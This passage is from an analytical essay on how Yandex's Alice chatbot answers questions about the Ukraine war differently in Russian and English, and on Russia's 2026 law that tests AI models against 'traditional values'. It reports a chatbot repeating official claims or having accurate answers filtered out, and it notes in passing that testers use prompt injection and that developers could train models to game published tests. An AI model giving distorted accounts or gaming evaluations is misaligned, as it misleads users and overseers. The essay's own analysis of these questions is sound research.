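Part of the gap could be chance. If Alice refused a quarter of Russian questions like those in the audit, it would still answer seven in a row about 13% of the time (0.75⁷ ≈ 0.13). If it refused half of them, the chance would be below 1%. So the audit is good evidence that Alice no longer refused most such questions in Russian, but Alice could still have been refusing a substantial minority of them.

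The two tests also examined different products. The Ghent researchers used a light model without the assistant, whereas Samokhodskyi used Alice itself, which has its own filters and can search the web. In the nine months or so between the two publications, Yandex replaced its models, and it built one of the new ones on a Chinese base. It may also have changed its rules, since Krainov had defended avoidance only "for now" and officials disliked it. If Yandex gave in to them, Alice might well repeat the official version in Russian and stay quiet in English. The audit's results are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has published a comparison of the same product's answers to identical questions before and after, so the apparent change may only reflect differences between the tests.

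The questions also differed. "Tell me about Hunter Biden" doesn't specify what the answer should cover, and a strict filter may block the whole subject. A question about whether Ukraine staged a massacre already contains the official claim, so the model can answer by confirming it.

The choice of questions also explains much of the difference between the two English tests. Russia Matters included several questions that didn't involve blame, such as how the war might end, and Alice answered those. Alice declined the two about who began the war, the closest to Samokhodskyi's question about who provoked it, so the two tests largely agree on blame for the war.

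Web search could move Alice's answers toward or away from the Russian government's position. In English, Alice could cite The Economist and a Ukrainian mapping group. When Kent asked about elections, Alice relied on three Russian websites, according to Straight Arrow News, and did not mention the government's influence over who can run. If Alice searches Yandex's own index in Russian, it won't find the blocked independent media.

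### The effect of the question's language

Alice's training text might also explain its answers in Russian. State media and pro-government outlets publish a great deal about the war in Russian, and a model trained on this material may repeat its claims without any instruction from Yandex.

DeepSeek's results give some support for this. In the audit it was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it endorsed Kremlin terms in two of its seven answers (29%). It called Ukraine's 2014 revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation". A Chinese company that wanted to promote Moscow's position would have little reason to do so only in Russian, so the training text is the likelier cause. But two answers are very few, and a year earlier DeepSeek had given Holod a fairly balanced account in Russian.

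Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, found a related effect in ChatGPT 5.2. He gave the model the English text of a 2019 statement by Ukrainian civil society groups to the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and asked for an analysis, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian. The Russian analysis called the signatories a "quasi-elite" that "substitutes for the people's mandate", while the Ukrainian one treated them as legitimate participants in democratic politics. The two analyses largely agreed on the facts. Smirnov used only one document and one conversation per language, so some of the contrast could be random, though it matches how the two countries' media write about such groups.

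Research on Chinese suggests the same. An earlier study that Noels and colleagues cite found that Western models avoid topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. Propaganda can also enter training data directly. In April 2026, DFRLab reported finding content from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin website network, in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training.

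These effects are much smaller than Alice's, though. In the audit, the four Western chatbots endorsed the Kremlin's claims in none of their 28 Russian answers, while Alice endorsed them in six of seven. Russian text alone doesn't make a model repeat those claims. The comparison is imperfect, because Western developers tune their models for accuracy and probably train them on a smaller share of Russian text. If the search technology that selected YandexGPT's first training texts drew on the censored index, the blacklist shaped what the model learned before any tuning began. Tuning matters too. *Russian scientists studied the cultural code of AI* (Gertsen, 2026), published in the magazine Profile, reports on a Russian study of cultural values which found that models absorb the values of the people who train them mainly during tuning. The study also found that the language of a question affected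 the answers more than the choice of model did.

Training text alone cannot explain the canned refusals or the disappearing answer about Bucha, but training text combined with a filter might. The model might draft an accurate answer in English, where most of its sources are accurate, and the official version in Russian. A filter that blocks statements punishable under the war-speech laws would then remove the accurate answer and let the official version through. This would produce roughly what Samokhodskyi saw without anyone having trained Alice to lie. So would safety tuning towards the official version in Russian. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could run a Yandex model on their own computers, without the company's filter, ask it the audit's questions many times, and compare versions from before and after tuning. The weights that Yandex released in 2026 make it possible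 at least to ask the questions without the filter.

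## 2026: a state test of values and what it does to the meaning of safety

Until 2026, journalists and independent researchers ran the public tests of what Alice would say about the war. The Russian government now plans to test models against Russian law and "traditional values" and to reward developers whose models pass. The legal basis is Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on supporting the development of AI technologies, which Putin signed on 26 July 2026. The law took effect on 1 September, but the provisions that create the rewards are due to start only on 1 March 2027.

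### The law and its two statuses

The law covers "large foundation models", general-purpose models that developers can build other software on. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), such a model performs many intellectual tasks at a human level and has at least one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, call the one-billion threshold relatively crude because it covers small models that run on local hardware as well as the largest commercial ones. YandexGPT 5 Pro, which Yandex built from a 32-billion-parameter model, is far above the threshold.

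A draft published in March had been much broader, covering the rights of individuals and dividing responsibilities between the companies that make models and those that deploy them. Lawyers, businesses and a presidential council on civil law criticized the drafting, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By June a narrower bill had replaced it, and the Duma passed that bill on 8 July. It has only 13 articles (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026), so most of the practical rules have to come from government by-laws.

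A model can qualify as "sovereign" or "national", and the requirements largely overlap. In both cases the developer must be a Russian legal entity, Russian-owned data centres inside the country must generate and store the answers, and the model must pass an assessment against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The main difference is that a sovereign model is fully Russian, while a national one may be built on foreign open models as long as a Russian company trains it in Russia, according to CNews (2026), a technology news site. Life (2026), a news site that the digital ministry helps to fund, adds that the developer of a national model must remain able to change its key characteristics without outside help.

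In return, developers get preference in state procurement, access to data from government information systems, and priority when particular sectors adopt AI. Education and public services would be the first of these sectors, according to SecurityLab's *Russian AI models will have to pass a test on traditional values* (2026).

Business FM (2026) describes the assessment as voluntary, and a chatbot without either status can stay on the market. Yandex may still be under pressure to apply. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that the four main Russian developers, Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and the telecoms company MTS, all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. If Sber's GigaChat received a status and Alice did not, Yandex could lose much of the market in schools and government offices.

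### How the values test would work

The values come from Presidential Decree No. 809 of November 2022. Its list includes life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families, justice, collectivism and historical memory. The government does not plan to write a separate list for AI.

In August the business daily Vedomosti reported in *Testing laboratories will check the spirituality and morality of AI* (2026) how officials and companies proposed to turn this into a procedure. The digital ministry would draft the criteria with the FSB, Russia's main security service, and FSTEC, which handles export control and technical security. A developer would first check its own model, then apply with a description of the model's architecture and filters. An accredited laboratory would review the results and run its own tests. Its report would go to a government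 commission, and the ministry would make the final decision.

SecurityLab reports that the laboratories would also try prompt injection, which means hiding commands in the input to make a model break its own rules. Safety researchers use this technique to test whether a chatbot can be tricked into giving dangerous instructions, but the laboratories could also use it to test whether one will make unlawful statements about the army.

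By the end of November the government had still not adopted the resolution. Dozhd (2026) found a draft on the state portal for proposed regulations, with a planned start date of 1 March 2027. Instead of the several accredited laboratories in the August scheme, the draft names the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, which would run the tests with federal funding. Developers would disclose the model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to its programming interface. The institute would compare the model's answers with reference data, partly using other neural networks as graders.

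The draft also provides for publishing the test tasks and updating them no more than once a year. Outsiders could then see what the state is asking and put the same questions to Alice. Developers could also train their models for those questions, so a high score might be weak evidence of how a model answers other questions.

Access through the interface has a similar weakness. If Yandex's filters sit behind that interface, the institute will be grading the model and the filters together, and a model that often drafts unacceptable answers could pass because a filter removes them. The ministry may not mind, since according to SecurityLab it wants to build on the tools that large Russian developers already use to block forbidden requests and control answers.

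The hardest problem is finding a way to score a model on values such as "justice" and "historical memory". Experts interviewed by Vedomosti wanted a single set of questions, reproducible results, and rules for retesting a model after an update. Retesting rules matter for a product like Alice because Yandex often changes the underlying models, so a certificate might apply to a model that Yandex has already replaced.

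### Yandex's part in the test

Yandex may have helped design the test. A source close to the digital ministry told Kommersant that the company had presented a concept for a national benchmark at a working group meeting on 13 August. A participant in the meeting confirmed this but said the project was only a concept, according to CNews's *Yandex is creating a test of AI's spiritual and moral values* (2026). The benchmark would compare models using test tasks and reference answers. The weekly newspaper Argumenty Nedeli (2026) said its purpose was to measure whether AI fits "the spirit of the times and the values of the country".

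Yandex denied this, saying it had taken part in a meeting on AI regulation but had not proposed any testing methods, RB.ru (2026) reported. Two anonymous people contradict the company, and it isn't possible to settle who is right. Yandex would have a reason to play down its role, because a developer that helps write a test and then takes it has an obvious advantage.

In August nobody had decided who would be responsible for the test's content, and the industry proposed a joint commission of officials, companies and experts. Who is responsible for the content matters more than the test's format. A task on historical memory could be about when the Second World War ended or about what happened in Bucha. If it is about Bucha, whoever writes the reference answer decides which account of the killings counts as correct.

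Yandex announced in July 2026 that all its Alice AI models had already received a different kind of certificate, under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Vedomosti headline, *Yandex has confirmed the safety of all generative models in the Alice AI family* (2026), goes further than the certificate. According to the company, the audit covered its processes for creating and deploying three models: one for language, one for images, and a multimodal one that handles more than one kind of input. Auditors applying the standard check whether an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. They could confirm that Yandex has an orderly procedure for deciding what Alice should say about Bucha without checking whether the answer is true.

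### Foreign foundations and open weights

The law's distinction between sovereign and national models reflects Russian AI's reliance on foreign models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all of the country's major models have foreign foundations. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and T-Bank and MTS have also built on Qwen. Sber says it trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers modelled the architecture on DeepSeek's, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets.

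YandexGPT 5 Pro could therefore qualify as a national model at most. In September 2026 Yandex openly released a newer model, Alice AI Foundation, reportedly trained from scratch. It could qualify as sovereign if "fully Russian" refers only to the training and not to the chips, since Russian developers mostly use Chinese or Western ones.

The release also lets outside researchers download the model's weights, the files that store the final values of its parameters. They can then run the model without Yandex's output filter, though its safety tuning remains.

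A researcher could ask the open model and Alice the Bucha question a hundred times each in Russian. If the open model usually answered accurately and Alice usually refused, a filter would be the likely cause of the refusals. If both repeated the official version, the training text or the tuning would be the more likely cause. A hundred answers would also show how often each model gives each kind of response to within about ten percentage points, which is much more precise than an audit with seven questions per language. The comparison has limits because Alice may run on a different version of the model and can search the web.

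### Three things that "safety" can protect

In a statement quoted by Life, the ministry says its new rules will "raise the safety of AI services for citizens and business". The Russian word, *bezopasnost*, means both safety and security. It also leaves open what is being protected, since safety tuning and output filters can protect a user from harm, a company from prosecution, or a government's account of events from contradiction.

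Protecting the public, keeping the developer out of court and pleasing the authorities usually lead a developer to the same response. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb serves all three aims, so it doesn't show which one the developer had in mind. The aims lead to different responses when a user asks what happened in Bucha.

| Answer about Bucha | Protects the user? | Protects the company in Russia? | Protects the state's account? |
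|---|---|---|---|
| Russian soldiers killed civilians | Best | Worst | Worst |
| Refusal | Leaves the user uninformed | Best | Partly |
| Ukraine staged it | Worst, because it misleads | Well | Best |

For the user, the accurate answer is best, ideally with a warning that repeating it in public could be a crime in Russia. A child might need gentler wording on an upsetting subject, but that wouldn't justify a false account. The company's ranking of the answers follows from the war-speech laws, and the state's follows from the complaints Medvedev and Fadeyev made in 2024.

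A values test could change which of these answers Yandex prefers. Suppose the test uses the official version as its reference answer, and awards one point for matching it, nothing for refusing, and minus *p* points for contradicting it. A model that gives the official version with probability *q*, and the accurate one otherwise, has an expected score of *q* − *p*(1 − *q*). This is higher than the zero it would get for refusing whenever *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). That threshold is 50% if the penalty is one point and 90% if it is nine.

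Krainov could defend avoidance because the threat of prosecution does not reward a developer whose model answers. Once a test awards points for the official version, the developer has something to gain from an answer, provided it can make the model give that version consistently.

An output filter makes this easier. If it reliably removes accurate drafts and lets the official version through, the penalty disappears and the expected score is *q*. Answering then scores higher than refusing, no matter how rarely the model produces the official version, and the legal risk is small. In Samokhodskyi's audit, Alice affirmed official claims in Russian and a filter removed an accurate answer in English, which is close to what such a test would reward. The test cannot have caused this behaviour, because the audit came out in January, six months before Putin signed the law.

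Whether this happens depends on details that remain open. The institute may leave the war out of its questions or count a polite refusal as a pass, and in either case Yandex could keep Alice silent on the war and still obtain a status. The test would put pressure on Yandex to have Alice affirm the official line only if the questions included disputed claims about the war and silence scored lower than agreement.

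### The argument for national values

Russian officials present the test as a defence against foreign influence. Putin told the AI Journey conference in Moscow on 26 November that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly suggests those very values to millions of users", and that research this year had confirmed what people had previously only sensed, according to the state broadcaster Vesti (2026). He also said that the sovereignty of "our thinking" was at stake, and asked public bodies to digitise more material for training Russian models, Kommersant (2026) reported. According to Dozhd, he wanted Russia to control the "safety, quality and behaviour" of its own models to keep foreign values from influencing society, a use of "safety" that has little to do with injury or crime.

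Alexander Zhuravsky, an official in the presidential administration, said in early November that the law should require a "sovereign, nationally oriented" AI that matches traditional values, according to Tatar-inform (2026). The July law already required this of models that seek a status, so he may have meant a wider obligation.

The premise is largely sound. The Russian study of cultural values that Gertsen reported supports it, and also found that YandexGPT and GigaChat, which developers tune in Russia, reproduce the Russian context more accurately. People in any country might reasonably want an assistant that knows their literature and doesn't treat American customs as the default. The study also suggests an answer to the complaint that a national model may be built on a Chinese one. If values enter mainly during tuning, Russian tuning could replace most of the values that came with Qwen.

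Who killed the civilians in Bucha is a question of fact, and people with very different values can agree on the answer. The law requires a single assessment to cover both values and Russian legislation, including the war-speech laws. A model could therefore fail for making a true statement even if that statement contradicted none of the values in Decree No. 809. Those values include life, dignity and justice, which could even support an honest account of the killings.

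Kuteynikov and Popovets make the broader criticism that the law does less to manage the risks of AI than to set up a system for supporting and controlling the companies that develop it. The drafting history supports them, since provisions on individual rights, which could have protected users directly, disappeared between March and June. That doesn't make every requirement a pretext. Keeping citizens' conversations in Russia, for example, may well protect them from foreign surveillance, though it also leaves them within reach of the FSB.

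### Local law and other chatbots

As Yandex's defenders can point out, every developer obeys the law where it operates, and Western companies have withheld political answers too. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh found in *The Silence of the LLMs* that Google's chatbot Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search had the information. On those questions, a Russian user would have learned no more from Bard than from Alice. Google has since renamed Bard Gemini, and in Samokhodskyi's audit Gemini endorsed none of the Kremlin's claims in Russian.

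Russia is not worse on every point of comparison. The war-speech laws are public, and if the institute publishes its test tasks, anyone will be able to read part of the standard that approved models must meet. The public still cannot see how Yandex translates the laws into filter triggers. Krainov also attributed Alice's silence to the risk of prosecution, a franker reason than technology companies often give, but Alice's users get only a stock line.

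Bard and Alice differ more in what happens after a refusal. Bard's users could turn to Google Search, whereas Alice refers its users to Yandex's censored index. Both chatbots withheld true statements, but Google could make Bard less cautious about Putin without breaking any law in its home country, while Yandex would have risked a criminal case by letting Alice make those statements.

Russians can also check Alice's answers against foreign chatbots, but the new law may make this harder. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that its final text covers large models available to users in Russia, so it may apply to foreign developers. They also expect that approved developers could gain protected markets. Foreign tools are still in everyday use, and even Life illustrated its article on the new rules with a picture made in ChatGPT. But OpenAI and Google could not obtain either status for their models without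 meeting the requirements on Russian ownership and data centres. If schools give priority to approved models, pupils may have the fewest opportunities to compare different chatbots' accounts of the war.
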